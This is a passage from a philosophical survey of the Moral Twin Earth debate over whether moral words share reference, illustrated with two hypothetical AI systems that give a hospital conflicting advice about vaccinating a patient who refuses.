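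Khoo and Knobe argue that people can quarrel over which norms to use, abstract as that question may seem, because people who put forward norms offer them as "guides for living". Such guides imply, for example, that we should not do what the norms forbid and should feel guilty if we do. Björkholm objects that this explanation relies on "should", a word A and B may also use differently. She adds that a dispute about which norms to adopt is different from a dispute about whether a particular act is wrong. Her second objection fits the hospital case, since the hospital asked about the patient, not about which norms its advisers would like to use.

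Björkholm's own solution is that people can share a question even if they use its key word for different properties. She calls such a question *opaque*. When the hospital asks whether the vaccination would be wrong, "wrong" serves as a placeholder, and several different claims count as complete answers:

| Yes | No |
|---|---|
| It would override consent | It would not override consent |
| It would lower wellbeing | It would not lower wellbeing |

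B uses "yes" to give the first answer, and A uses "no" to give the second. Both claims are true, but neither system accepts that the other's claim settles the question, so it stays open. By contrast, if one speaker says that Jim is tall, meaning for a twelve-year-old, and another says that he isn't, meaning for a grown man, each has a definite question in mind and wrongly assumes that the other is answering the same one. Their dispute ends when they discover the mistake.

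This rightly keeps the topic on the vaccination. But it is less clear why A and B should keep treating the four answers as answers to one question once they know what each other's words refer to. Björkholm's answer is that people in a conversation cooperate and take themselves to share an inquiry, which describes what A and B are doing without quite explaining it. The obvious explanation is that the hospital has to decide what to do with the patient, and the two systems favour different decisions. If so, their opposed attitudes or plans keep the question open.

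### A further conflict of belief

Elliott and Isserow argue that when two moral practices are similar enough for us to sense a disagreement, the people who follow them probably have conflicting beliefs, even if their moral words refer to different properties. Their argument doesn't require A and B to have opposed attitudes or a stake in how anyone uses a word.

They first separate disagreements from disputes. Two people *disagree* about a question when they have incompatible beliefs about its answer, whether or not they realise it. They have a *dispute* when they try to express what they take to be a disagreement. The attempt can fail even when the two people do disagree. For example, someone at a lecture may sense that the speaker is mistaken but raise a clumsy objection that is compatible with everything the speaker said.

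In one of Elliott and Isserow's examples, Sonya, who comes from Earth, argues with Evil Kano, who comes from another world and seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. She then discovers that "conscious" in his language means "able to speak". She had partly misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture anything that can speak. It follows that it is fine to torture conscious beings who can speak, and Sonya denies this. If his word "torture" had instead meant "play with", they would have had nothing left to argue about.

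Weatherman Kano has told Sonya that their match will begin the next time it rains. He sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. She replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks could be true, since there might be rain clouds in the west that neither has noticed. But given what they both believe about the clouds and the match, Sonya has conveyed that Kano is mistaken.

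Elliott and Isserow then return to Moral Twin Earth. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it is not. Let P be what she states and not-Q be what he states. They grant for the sake of argument that P and not-Q are both true, because "obligatory" refers to different properties in the two languages. Their argument then runs:

1. Sonya believes P. She also believes that what she calls "obligations" usually give people especially weighty reasons that have nothing to do with self-interest.
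2. She therefore believes R, that there are usually especially weighty reasons of this kind to give to charity.
3. Kano believes not-Q. He also believes that the weighty reasons that have nothing to do with self-interest come from what *he* calls "obligations".
4. He therefore believes that R is false.
5. R contains no moral word that the two use differently, so Sonya and Kano have incompatible beliefs.

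They think this points to a larger conflict. Given his beliefs, Kano must deny either that giving to charity is obligatory in Sonya's sense or that such obligations matter as much as she thinks.

In the hospital case, R could be the claim that there is a weighty reason, apart from anyone's self-interest, to leave the patient unvaccinated. B accepts R because it thinks there are such reasons against anything it calls "wrong". A rejects R if it thinks there are such reasons *only* against acts it calls "wrong". If A instead thought that a refusal could give the hospital such a reason not to vaccinate even when vaccinating would not be wrong, it could accept R without changing its verdict. Elliott and Isserow simplify their example by assuming that moral and self-interested reasons are the only kinds, and they note that readers who recognise other kinds can adjust R.

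This account requires A and B to have general beliefs about what follows from an act's being wrong. They don't need to know of each other, although they would need beliefs about each other's beliefs to express their disagreement as indirectly as Sonya does with her remark about the wind. If A used "wrong" only as a label for some acts, nothing about reasons would follow from an act's being wrong. Elliott and Isserow accept that there would then be no conflict except over labels.

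Elliott and Isserow also answer the charge of chauvinism with the idea that a moral word gets its meaning from its place in a moral theory. Horgan and Timmons had argued that, for a moral functionalist, people with a different folk morality could not have our moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply that Sonya can learn how Kano's "obligatory" relates to his other moral words and to the rest of the world, and can then understand what he means by it without accepting his theory. In the same way, A could work out what B means by "wrong", and even state B's theory accurately in its own terms.

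R is just an example, and Elliott and Isserow claim only that such a conflict is likely. Someone might object that Sonya and Kano could also use "reason" differently. Elliott and Isserow reply that we can understand reasons, and how to balance different kinds of reasons, without any moral concepts, as a society of complete egoists could. They also set aside the worry that a difference in moral theory changes the meaning of every other word, because naturalists need not accept the view of language behind it.

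Critics can still imagine a planet whose people apply *all* their normative words, including "reason" and "ought", to different things than we do. Elliott and Isserow reply that that planet's normative theory and ours would then probably conflict somewhere over the non-normative world, which includes how people feel and behave. If "reason" and "ought" are connected to that world in similar ways in both theories but refer to different things, the theories' claims about it are unlikely to be consistent.

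This is the weakest part of the argument when applied to A and B. They agree about the patient's consent and wellbeing, and they could also agree about how patients and doctors would feel and act. If they agreed about every non-normative fact, they could not disagree about any version of R that concerns the non-normative world. Some of their apparently conflicting beliefs might also concern different people. A might believe that the people A advises usually avoid what they call "wrong", B might believe the same about the people B advises, and both could be right, just as Kara and Tim were about the rain. Since Elliott and Isserow argue only that a conflict is likely, such a pair of systems doesn't refute them. But Horgan and Timmons can stipulate such a pair, and many readers would still think that A and B disagreed.

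### Whether either system is mistaken

People who heard A and B advise the hospital would probably think that the systems were opposed and that one of them was mistaken about the vaccination. Elliott and Isserow describe the usual assumption about moral disputes as "If she is right, then he is wrong." Cody and Sally are also opposed, but neither is mistaken about coffee or beer. An account that treats A and B too much like Cody and Sally therefore explains only part of this reaction.

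The attitude account has trouble explaining how either system could be mistaken, because A's belief about wellbeing and B's belief about consent are both true, and the account doesn't imply that either system's attitude is incorrect. Defenders can reply that people may think one party is mistaken because they don't notice that the words refer to different properties. They can also question how widespread this thought is, since experiments suggest that people are less inclined to insist that one party is mistaken when the parties come from very different cultures. Khoo and Knobe welcome this result and designed their account to allow for it. But philosophers who know exactly what the words refer to in Moral Twin Earth often still think that one side is mistaken, and a failure to notice the difference in reference can't explain why they think so.

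Merli's proposal has the same difficulty with the final "ought", because an expressivist about that word doesn't think it describes anything. The proposal does preserve the naturalist's claim that moral judgments can be true. But the hospital also wants to know which advice to follow, and no natural fact about wrongness would show that either system's final "ought" was false.

Elliott and Isserow's account does better, because R and its denial cannot both be true. At least one system is mistaken, though perhaps not in what it literally said about the vaccination. But this works only if A and B use "reason" to refer to the same thing. Suppose the weighty reasons in A's sense all concern wellbeing, while those in B's sense can also concern consent. Then A correctly denies that there is a weighty reason in its sense to leave the patient unvaccinated, and B correctly says that there is one in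 its own sense.

Elliott and Isserow answer that in the original Moral Twin Earth case, the two peoples' wider views about reasons are probably similar enough for "reason" to have one referent, even if "obligatory" has two. They may well be right about that case. But on this answer, a naturalist who wants to say that A or B is mistaken still needs a word with a shared referent, though that word is now "reason" rather than "wrong".

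## Whether judgments about the imagined case are evidence

Dowell argues that the judgment that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree is no evidence about what moral words mean, even if every reader shares it. Every answer so far has either relied on that judgment or tried to explain it away. If Dowell is right, naturalists don't need to do either.

Horgan and Timmons's argument assumes that competent speakers have an intuitive mastery of the norms that govern meaning, as Geirsson (2014) points out in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*. This is reasonable for a language the speakers know. English speakers can tell, without studying linguistics, that "here" can refer to a different place when someone else says it. But the people of Moral Twin Earth speak Twin English, which no reader has learned. To judge that they contradict us, a reader has to judge that one of their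 words is close enough in meaning to one of ours. Dowell sees no reason to think that people can do this just because they can use "right" in English.

### What a competent speaker has to know

Dowell compares "right" with "elm". Someone who can talk about elms with the neighbours is competent with the word "elm". We could describe an imaginary language to this person, including a word that its speakers use in somewhat similar ways, and ask whether it means the same as "elm". If competence included the ability to answer, then either everyone who can talk about elms can compare "elm" with a word in any possible language, or many people who talk about elms without any trouble are not competent with the word. Dowell finds both implausible, and thinks nobody would make this demand for ordinary descriptive words. So anyone who makes it for "right" needs to give a reason.

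She also draws on research into how children learn words. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, and learned many of them from a single encounter. When experimenters show children a familiar object and an unfamiliar one and use a new word, the children reliably pick the unfamiliar object, even though unfamiliarity is not part of the word's meaning. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and know it mainly from bathtubs and sippy cups, while a sighted child may know it from the ocean. Each can ask for water and get it, but neither has a method of recognising water that would work everywhere. Children learn moral words early too, and it is hard to believe that a child who can say "that's wrong" already has the skills of a linguist decoding an unknown language.

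People learning a foreign language often notice which words match their own, but they usually do this by talking to speakers who correct their mistakes. Readers of Horgan and Timmons have only a short description of Moral Twin Earth and can't talk to its inhabitants.

Judgments about reference also vary among competent speakers. In 2004 Machery and colleagues found cultural differences in what people think proper names refer to. *Moral valence and semantic intuitions* reports such differences again with new stories, and finds no sign that the wrongdoing in the original stories had distorted the answers. These results make it risky for philosophers to assume that other speakers share their judgments, though the results don't show that judgments about moral words vary in the same way.

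### Whether "water" is different

Horgan and Timmons modelled their thought experiment on Putnam's, so they can ask why philosophers should trust readers about "water" but not about "wrong". Dowell replies that the two cases call for different judgments. Putnam asks readers whether XYZ is water, so they use their own word to classify a liquid. If knowing the word involves following a rule, such as applying it only to the same liquid as the local samples, their answers will reveal the rule. Horgan and Timmons ask readers to compare words in two languages. Someone could know the rule for every word in English and still not know how similar a foreign word must be to an English one to mean the same thing.

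This reply leaves Putnam's argument intact, but the research on children challenges it. If two children can both use "water" competently while recognising water in quite different ways, there may be no shared rule for readers' answers to reveal.

Dowell suggests that naturalists could adopt Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning instead. Very roughly, Millikan holds that a word refers to whatever its successful uses had to correspond to for people to keep using it. Her simplest example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers take cover. A slap means danger even though most slaps are false alarms, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. Similarly, "water" referred to H2O on Earth in 1750 because people there had been drinking and talking about H2O. XYZ had played no part in keeping the word in use.

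Dowell's argument, taken this far, undermines Putnam's case as evidence but doesn't refute his conclusion. On Millikan's theory, too, "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, whatever readers think about the case. Dowell's argument doesn't require all of Millikan's theory to be right. She says that if we don't yet know what competence with a word involves, we shouldn't assume that it makes us good judges of imaginary languages.

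Sinhababu designed the case of the injured astronaut partly to avoid this argument. The astronaut only has to judge whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge, which is the same kind of judgment as whether XYZ is water. The case also counts against Millikan's theory. Even if the nurse explained which property kept moral words in use on the astronaut's home planet, the astronaut could still think that people there had passed down a mistake. Sinhababu adds that Millikan's theory matches readers' judgments about XYZ, so a naturalist who adopts it has to explain why the same readers would go wrong about the astronaut.

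Dowell could answer that being right about one case doesn't make readers reliable, just as the blind child who recognises water in the bathtub may not recognise it in a glass. This is fair, but it would also rule out many of the imaginary cases that philosophers use to choose between theories of reference. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, observes that few naturalists have simply denied that such judgments are evidence, though he thinks this denial should appeal to those with radical views about method.

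Dowell's argument is therefore strong against the two-planet version and weaker against the astronaut version. It also concerns only disagreement about what is *true*. Hospital staff don't need a theory of meaning to see that A's and B's advice about the second patient conflicts. The argument doesn't dispute that judgment, so it doesn't count against philosophers who explain the disagreement by opposed attitudes or plans. It does block the inference from "they disagree" to "they mean the same thing".

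A and B also differ from the twins in that both produce English sentences. Their readers have a lot of practice noticing when another English speaker uses a word oddly. But all that practice was with people, and it may not help them judge what an AI system's word refers to.

### Whether the story leaves too much out

Other critics accept that readers can judge such cases but think this one lacks important details. Merli asks us to imagine that both planets have finished inquiring and, as Horgan and Timmons stipulate, still hold different moral theories. We have settled on consequentialism and think we have a decisive objection to every argument for deontology. The twins think they have a decisive reply to each objection. Neither side can offer an argument that the other hasn't already considered and rejected, so we might doubt that the two sides are discussing the same subject.

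Merli also explains why it seems otherwise to us now. Most of us find something right in both theories, so each one sounds like a contribution to our own debate. By the end of inquiry we would have given up the deontological part of our thinking. Merli says we should defer to our later selves because they would know more than we do, and they would deny that the twins meant the same thing by "right".

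McPherson objects that "the end of inquiry" could mean two things. It could mean only that people have stopped inquiring, perhaps because propaganda persuaded them all. But people misled by propaganda can still be talking about the same thing as everyone else, as the followers of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko were when they held false theories about heredity. Alternatively, the phrase could mean the end of *ideal* inquiry. But then we and the twins would probably disagree about what makes moral inquiry ideal, and Horgan and Timmons could construct a new thought experiment about the word "ideal".

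Merli concedes that the argument works only if the two final theories are very different. If they were similar but still gave "right" two different referents, even our better-informed selves might think that we and the twins were talking about the same thing. He doubts that two such similar theories could both survive full scrutiny, but admits that he has not shown this. Running out of arguments also probably does not mean that people have stopped talking about the same thing. Two historians could exhaust the evidence about who started a fire and still disagree about who did it.

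In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy (2011) says the imagined case leaves out what explains the moral difference between the planets. Levy argues that, depending on the explanation, the twins either agree with us after all or are not making moral claims.

Horgan and Timmons do offer a partial explanation, suggesting that the twins may feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and sympathy less. If breaking a promise therefore causes much more misery there than here, the twins might share our principles and apply them to different circumstances. But this would not explain opposite verdicts on the same act, and A and B judged the same 1,000 acts. The other half of Levy's argument could still apply to A and B if they used "wrong" only to sort records. But the twins use their moral words in nearly all the ways we use ours. Anyone who denies that the twins are moralizing has to say what is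 missing, and will probably be accused of chauvinism again.

### Whether the comparison misleads us

Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson argued in 1999 that Moral Twin Earth is too unlike Putnam's Twin Earth for our reactions to the two cases to be comparable. Geirsson lists three differences they describe:

- XYZ is fictional, whereas consequentialism and deontology are real theories with real supporters.
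- There is no XYZ on Earth, but acts on both planets can have both of the moral properties.
- The moral properties are functional, so what matters is the role something plays, whereas what makes a liquid water is its chemical make-up.

Michael Rubin replied in 2008 that none of this gives us good reason to distrust our judgment about the moral case. An example with metals supports him on the second difference. Suppose both planets have gold and copper, but people on the other planet call copper "gold". If one of them calls a copper ring "gold" and we say it isn't, nobody who knows how they use the word will think we disagree about the ring. So the presence of both properties on both planets cannot by itself produce the sense of disagreement.

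McPherson adds that making the moral case exactly like Putnam's would mean removing one of the moral properties from Moral Twin Earth. That would make the planet so strange that our judgments about it might be unreliable. Horgan and Timmons can avoid the problem by giving up the exact parallel, which their argument doesn't need.

A naturalist can also try to debunk the judgment by explaining why people would have it even if Boyd's theory were true. People might, for example, assume out of habit that the speakers are talking about the same thing. Horgan and Timmons reply that trusting the judgment is part of the best overall explanation of why people have it. This is hard to settle by reflection alone, but if habit produces the judgment, it should be strongest when the speakers are like us and weaker when they are very different.

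### What people say

Psychologists have asked people about moral disputes between speakers of both kinds. Early studies seemed to show that most people think a moral question has one correct answer. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, about 78% of participants said that when two people disagreed about hitting others, one was right and the other wrong. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues put a similar dispute to children, and all the 5- and 7-year-olds said that only one side could be right.

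Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants gave these answers because they pictured two people much like themselves. Similarly, Americans may say that someone who denies that January is a winter month must be wrong, until they are reminded that it is a summer month in Australia.

To test this, they gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two stories. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks each act is wrong, and a second judge thinks it is permissible. The second judge is a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior culture in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial who has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants there to be more equilateral pentagons. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed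 that at least one of the judges must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the Amazonian and 3.2 for the extraterrestrial.

A study with 151 students in Singapore gave a similar pattern, so the result doesn't just reflect American politeness about other cultures. Another 61 students saw all three judges side by side and still rated them differently, at 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they evidently didn't see the difference as a mistake to correct. In a fourth study, the ratings depended mainly on who was judging the act, and it made little difference whether the person who committed it was American or Algerian.

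Participants responded differently to factual and moral disagreements. When the Amazonian believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, the average was 5.5. It was only 3.3 when he saw nothing wrong in robbing the Red Cross or in going shopping instead of taking a sick child to hospital as promised. A final study checked whether participants took "incorrect" to mean "unreasonable", and they seem not to have. They were less willing to say that one side must be incorrect about the moral cases than about the factual ones (2.9 against 4.7), but *more* willing to say that one side must lack good reasons (4.4 against 3.0).

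None of these studies tested whether people think the two judges *disagree*, but Khoo and Knobe tested that separately. In their stories, a man called Jim overhears someone say that the stabbing wasn't morally wrong, and objects that it was. In Experiment 1, with 248 participants, some rated whether at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In Experiment 2, with 521 participants, they replaced the second question with a direct one about whether the two speakers disagree.

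| Who sees nothing wrong | Exp. 1: one must be incorrect | Exp. 1: "No" is appropriate | Exp. 2: one must be incorrect | Exp. 2: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| An Amazonian | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The ratings for "incorrect" fall as the speaker becomes stranger, while the ratings for disagreement hardly change. In Experiment 1 the gap between the two ratings was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial, but in the larger Experiment 2 it was significant in every row. Experiment 3, with 299 participants, used only extraterrestrial speakers. For the stabbing, the averages were 3.7 for "incorrect" and 5.1 for "No". When the extraterrestrial said that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter, the averages were 5.2 and 5.6, and the difference was not significant.

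These results count against the habit explanation, at least as an account of why people think the parties *disagree*, since they think so almost as readily about extraterrestrials. Habit might still explain why they think one party must be mistaken. The results also support Horgan and Timmons's claim that moral disagreement is possible despite large differences between speakers. But they count against inferring a shared meaning from disagreement, since many participants seem to allow that two speakers can disagree about a moral question without either being incorrect.

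Khoo and Knobe don't assume that the participants are right about morality. They compare their question to one about two people in different places, where one says "the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and the other says that it isn't. Someone who knows no physics might say that both can be correct. That answer would be false, but it would show that the person understands how "here" works. Their question about "No" is also closer to evidence that Dowell accepts, because it is about which uses of language are appropriate, and she allows that speakers are good judges of this in their own language.

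The averages are limited evidence of what individual participants thought, however. Each participant in these experiments answered only one of the two questions, so nobody said both that the speakers disagreed and that they could both be correct. Individual answers also varied widely. The average of 4.2 for the extraterrestrial in Experiment 2, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, may combine many people who were sure that someone was mistaken with many who were sure that both speakers could be right.

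Questions like these may also measure something other than what people think about moral truth. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright raised this worry and designed a new survey in response, which they reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020). Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, and many thought moral truth depends on a person's own beliefs and those of their culture. This fits the suggestion that people insist on one correct answer mainly when they assume the speakers share a standard.

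The experiments also don't test Moral Twin Earth. Nobody told the participants which natural properties the speakers' words tracked, or that the words played the same role in both communities. An extraterrestrial who cares about pentagons is more like Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters than like a twin who feels guilt and argues about charity. Some participants may have given low ratings for "incorrect" because they doubted that such a being had moral beliefs.

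A and B are hard to place on this scale. They both write English and apply standards that people recognise, so participants might treat them like two fellow students and say that one must be mistaken about the doctor. But participants might also think of an AI system as a very foreign kind of mind, in which case the results for extraterrestrials would be a better guide. Either way, we should expect most people to say that A and B disagree, though none of the speakers in these experiments was an AI system. People might give that answer just because the two systems offer opposite advice, so it wouldn't show that "wrong" has one referent for both systems. A better experiment would explain what each system's verdicts track, then ask each participant whether the systems disagree and whether one must be mistaken.

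## Whether settling what the words refer to settles what to do

With a correct theory of reference, the hospital could determine whether A's and B's moral words refer to the same property. It would still have a second patient who refuses the vaccine and two systems giving opposite advice about what to do. Some philosophers think this practical conflict is the deeper problem and that no discovery about reference could resolve it.

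### Two communities with different words for "right"

Eklund raised the problem in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. As he explains in *Reply to Critics*, it begins with a community he calls the Others, whose word "right" guides action as ours does but applies to different acts. Horgan and Timmons would ask whether we and the Others disagree. Eklund assumes that the two words refer to different properties, and asks which of them to go by when deciding how to act.

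The obvious answer, to go by whichever word it is right to go by, has the same weakness as Dogramaci's complacent reply, because the Others can say it too, in their own sense of "right". In Eklund's notation, which marks the Others' concepts with a star, we have reasons to use our concepts and they have reasons* to use theirs. Each community may know every fact that its own words describe. McPherson calls the situation an "alarming symmetry".

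Many realists can accept this, since they ask only for moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, and both communities have those. Eklund (2026) calls this view *mere realism* in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. An *ardent realist* also wants reality itself to favour some ways of acting over others. If all we can say is that some acts are right and others are right*, reality doesn't seem to favour either. Eklund admits that "favour" is a metaphor, but he thinks it captures what many realists have wanted. He isn't an ardent realist himself, and suspects that there may be no further question about which concepts to use.

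An ardent realist has to say what makes one community's concepts privileged. If "privileged" is itself a normative word, the Others can reply that their concepts are privileged*. If it is purely descriptive, using it seems to change the subject, because someone wondering how to act isn't wondering which concept has some descriptive feature.

The descriptive feature that realists most often suggest is eliteness, which reference magnetists already use to explain what moral words refer to. Eklund (2017) objects with an example of two communities that apply the word "tasty" to different foods. One community happens to like food that contains a certain chemical element, so its "tasty" may refer to a more elite property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. Similarly, if lowering wellbeing were more elite than overriding consent, we might learn what "wrong" refers to, but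 it is hard to see why the hospital should vaccinate anyone because of it.

An ardent realist could object that food is a poor comparison, since few people think that reality favours some tastes over others. That is true, but it doesn't help the appeal to eliteness. If reality does favour some acts, the realist should appeal to that directly, and would still have to explain what the favouring consists in.

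Eklund thinks the ardent realist's best hope is to show that the Others are impossible. Referential normativity, the thesis that a word's role fixes its reference, would rule them out. But this might not be enough. Eklund imagines a capricious god who decrees that all words with the role of "right" apply to the same acts. The Others would then be impossible, but the decree would give nobody any reason to perform those acts. A community might also use concepts whose roles differ slightly from those of our own. Referential normativity wouldn't guarantee that these concepts shared the reference of ours, so we could still wonder which to use.

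McPherson goes further and argues that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure ardent realism. A comparison from Eklund helps explain why. If only one person has ever sung a certain song, that performance is trivially the best so far, however good or bad it was. Our concept of rightness could likewise have no rivals and still not be one that reality favours. Eklund replies that ruling out rivals is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. If that fails too, he says, that counts against ardent realism.

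Stephanie Leary thinks Eklund is wrong to look for the solution in a theory of reference, because ardent realism is a claim about the world and not about words. As Eklund reports it, Leary's reply gives an account of what makes a property normative, and suggests that the ardent realist can treat normative privilege as primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains it. Leary seems right that a theory of reference can't make reality favour anything. Every theory also has to treat something as primitive, so doing that is not in itself an objection to the realist. But the Others could treat privilege* as primitive too. Leary's realist has to insist that only one of the two is real privilege, and can't show the Others which one it is.

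### Someone who knows both sets of facts

Clarke-Doane poses the problem for one person instead of two communities. This person is a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has mastered both planets' moral words and knows all the facts that either vocabulary can express. The visitor could kill one person to save five. By stipulation, the visitor ought to do it. The visitor also knows that they *ought-twin* not to, where "ought-twin" refers to whatever "ought" refers to on Moral Twin Earth. Clarke-Doane argues that the visitor still has to decide whether to do it.

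Clarke-Doane calls this the new open question. Moore argued that someone could know every descriptive fact about an act and still sensibly ask whether it was good. Clarke-Doane argues that someone could also know that an act was good, rational and what they ought to do, and still sensibly ask whether to do it. The visitor ought to go by what they ought to do, but they also ought-twin to go by what they ought-twin to do.

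The argument doesn't depend on any theory of reference. Even if reference magnetism guaranteed that both planets used "ought" for the same property, the other property would still exist, and the visitor could still consider acting on it. Clarke-Doane says an omniscient expert on meaning couldn't make the visitor's decision. Clarke-Doane (2024) also points out in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* that the argument applies to non-naturalists too, because moral properties could have rivals even if science couldn't study any of them.

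Clarke-Doane, in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, contrasts moral questions with questions in geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that two lines leaning towards each other will eventually meet. They do in Euclidean geometry but needn't in some other geometries, and a pure mathematician who knows this has no reason to keep asking whether the postulate is *really* true. Suppose, though, that someone is wondering whether to tell a lie that would do more good than harm. If they learn that one moral theory is true of rightness and a conflicting one is true of rightness-twin, they still have to decide whether to lie.

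Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, doubts that the mere existence of another property could cause so much trouble. He defines "ought+" so that it applies to exactly what we ought to do, except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists too, but no one deciding whether to help needs to worry about it. Someone could dismiss ought-twin in the same way, arguing that we care about what we ought to do, and have reason to, so the existence of other properties changes nothing.

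Clarke-Doane therefore needs a difference between ought-twin and ought+. One difference is that a whole community deliberates, praises and blames using ought-twin. But if we discovered a community that did all this with ought+, most of us would probably still help the pedestrian without a second thought. Ought-twin may be harder to dismiss because many of us are already drawn to both consequentialism and deontology. If so, the argument is psychologically compelling only in some cases. Clarke-Doane could answer that the argument doesn't depend on being psychologically compelling, because ignoring ought+ is still a decision, even if it is an easy one.

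### Four ways to close the question

Clarke-Doane considers four replies that a realist might make. One relies on *externalism* about motivation, the view that someone can know what they ought to do without being at all motivated to do it. An externalist won't be surprised that the visitor's knowledge doesn't lead to action. Clarke-Doane answers that his argument concerns deliberation, not motivation, and that being motivated to do something is different from deciding to do it. A weak-willed person may feel strongly motivated to do something they have decided against. The visitor may be highly motivated to do what they ought to do without having decided whether to do it.

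A second reply is that "ought" refers to a more natural property than "ought-twin" does, in the sense Eklund calls "elite". Clarke-Doane uses the "tasty" example here. If naturalness is not normative, it has no bearing on what to do. If it is normative, the property "ought-twin" refers to may be natural-twin, and the visitor has to decide which kind of naturalness to go by.

The realist could instead deny that rival properties exist. On a *sparse* view, not every meaningful predicate corresponds to a property, so perhaps nothing corresponds to "ought-twin". Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to cut the number of properties drastically and still keep the normative ones. He also thinks the visitor could ask whether to consult normative properties at all. As Simon Blackburn put it, "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

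To show that this question makes sense, Clarke-Doane uses the example of a drowning child. To decide whether to help, you need to know that the child is drowning and that you can swim, but you don't need to check whether helping would be good. Bernard Williams said that someone who does check has "one thought too many". Even if Williams is wrong, Clarke-Doane needs only the possibility of deliberating without consulting normative facts, because anyone who can deliberate that way can ask whether to do so.

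In her 2025 response to Clarke-Doane, Sarah McGrath defends the idea that "ought" has no rivals. Some philosophers of mind think that consciousness has none, because a creature is either conscious or not, and there is no slightly different property of being conscious* that would do as well. McGrath suggests that the same could be true of normative properties. She also allows that people may deliberate directly from the underlying facts, as the rescuer does. Moral theories would then explain *why* certain things are the things to do, much as linguists describe the rules of grammar without telling anyone how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. That seems too harsh, because an explanation of why rescuing the child is the thing to do could help in a less obvious case, such as the second patient's. But if A and B each had such an explanation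 for their own advice, neither explanation would persuade the other system to change its advice.

Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, suggest a different source for the trouble. They criticize T. M. Scanlon's view that claims about reasons are true if they meet the standards of their own domain and don't conflict with other domains, such as science. They object that this makes it too easy for something to count as existing. If someone worked out a sufficiently orderly way of talking about magical elves in a causally isolated part of the universe, Scanlon would apparently have to accept that the elves exist. Similarly, a coherent practice of talking about "schmeasons" could be as good as our practice of talking about reasons. McPherson had already argued in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2011) that realists must explain what sets the correct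 normative system apart from other sets of standards.

This suggests that rivals are a problem only for philosophers who think little is required for a moral claim to be true, and that realists who require more can avoid it. Eklund doubts this because he thinks the alternative properties are liable to exist on any reasonable view. He is clearly right about A and B, since some acts lower wellbeing and some override consent whether or not Scanlon's view is correct. But McPherson's demand for an explanation is fair, and it applies to every ardent realist, including Enoch.

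### Whether knowing can be deciding

The most fundamental reply is that knowing what one ought to do already settles what to do, so a visitor who really knows that they ought to kill the one has no further question to ask. Clarke-Doane responds with another dilemma. If it is a fact that this knowledge settles the question, then it is also a fact that knowing what one ought-twin to do *settles-twin* it, and the visitor must choose between settling and settling-twin. If calling the question settled instead expresses a commitment, then the regress stops because the visitor has made a commitment, not because they have learned something.

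This response may be too easy. Clarke-Doane can attach "twin" to any word the realist uses, but as Eklund's "ought+" shows, defining a new word doesn't always raise a real question. A realist could say that the visitor was trying to settle what to do, and that settling-twin is something else. Clarke-Doane would have to show that someone can know what they ought to do, in the fullest sense, and still be undecided without being confused or weak-willed. He thinks the visitor is such a person. Someone who accepts the realist's reply will say that the visitor hasn't yet fully grasped what "ought" means, so each side describes the visitor in a way that assumes what the other denies.

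In McGrath's example, facts about what will happen do seem to settle what to expect. If you know that it will rain tomorrow, you don't then have to decide whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that facts about what will happen don't entail what we ought to expect. He adds that even someone who accepts an argument's premises may doubt a rule of inference, and so may still wonder whether to accept the conclusion.

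McGrath's example seems to survive this, because knowing that it will rain already involves expecting rain, so nobody has to infer that they should expect it. But this close connection also limits what the example shows, because we can't assume that knowing one ought to do something similarly involves intending to do it. People often know that they ought to phone their parents and don't intend to.

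Clarke-Doane says the regress stops at decisions simply because we can only do one thing. The visitor can believe both that they ought to kill the one and that they ought-twin not to, but they can't both kill and not kill. Clarke-Doane concludes that the only theories that avoid the problem are those on which asking what one ought to do is, at bottom, asking what to do. Expressivists such as Gibbard hold such a view.

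Eklund agrees that expressivism about "what to do" could explain why a question seems to remain when all the facts are in, since the question calls for a decision and no fact could answer it. But he denies that expressivism can give ardent realists what they want. Camil Golub argues that it can, because if the Others' concepts really compete with ours, we can make an ordinary moral case that our claims are true and theirs are false, which would show that reality privileges our concepts. Eklund asks why ours would be true and theirs false. If the answer is that the world is that way, any realist could have given it. If calling our claims "true" just repeats our approval of certain acts, the Others can do the same for their claims.

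### Moral status and shmoral status

Dasgupta comes to a similar conclusion through a more general distinction between whether a judgment is true and whether it uses the right concepts. Dasgupta imagines two teams of geologists. One reports that all emeralds are green, and the other that all *gremeralds* are *grue*. A gremerald is either an emerald first observed before 2050 or a sapphire not observed until later, and something is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed until later. Both reports are true, but the second team is sorting stones in a bizarre way.

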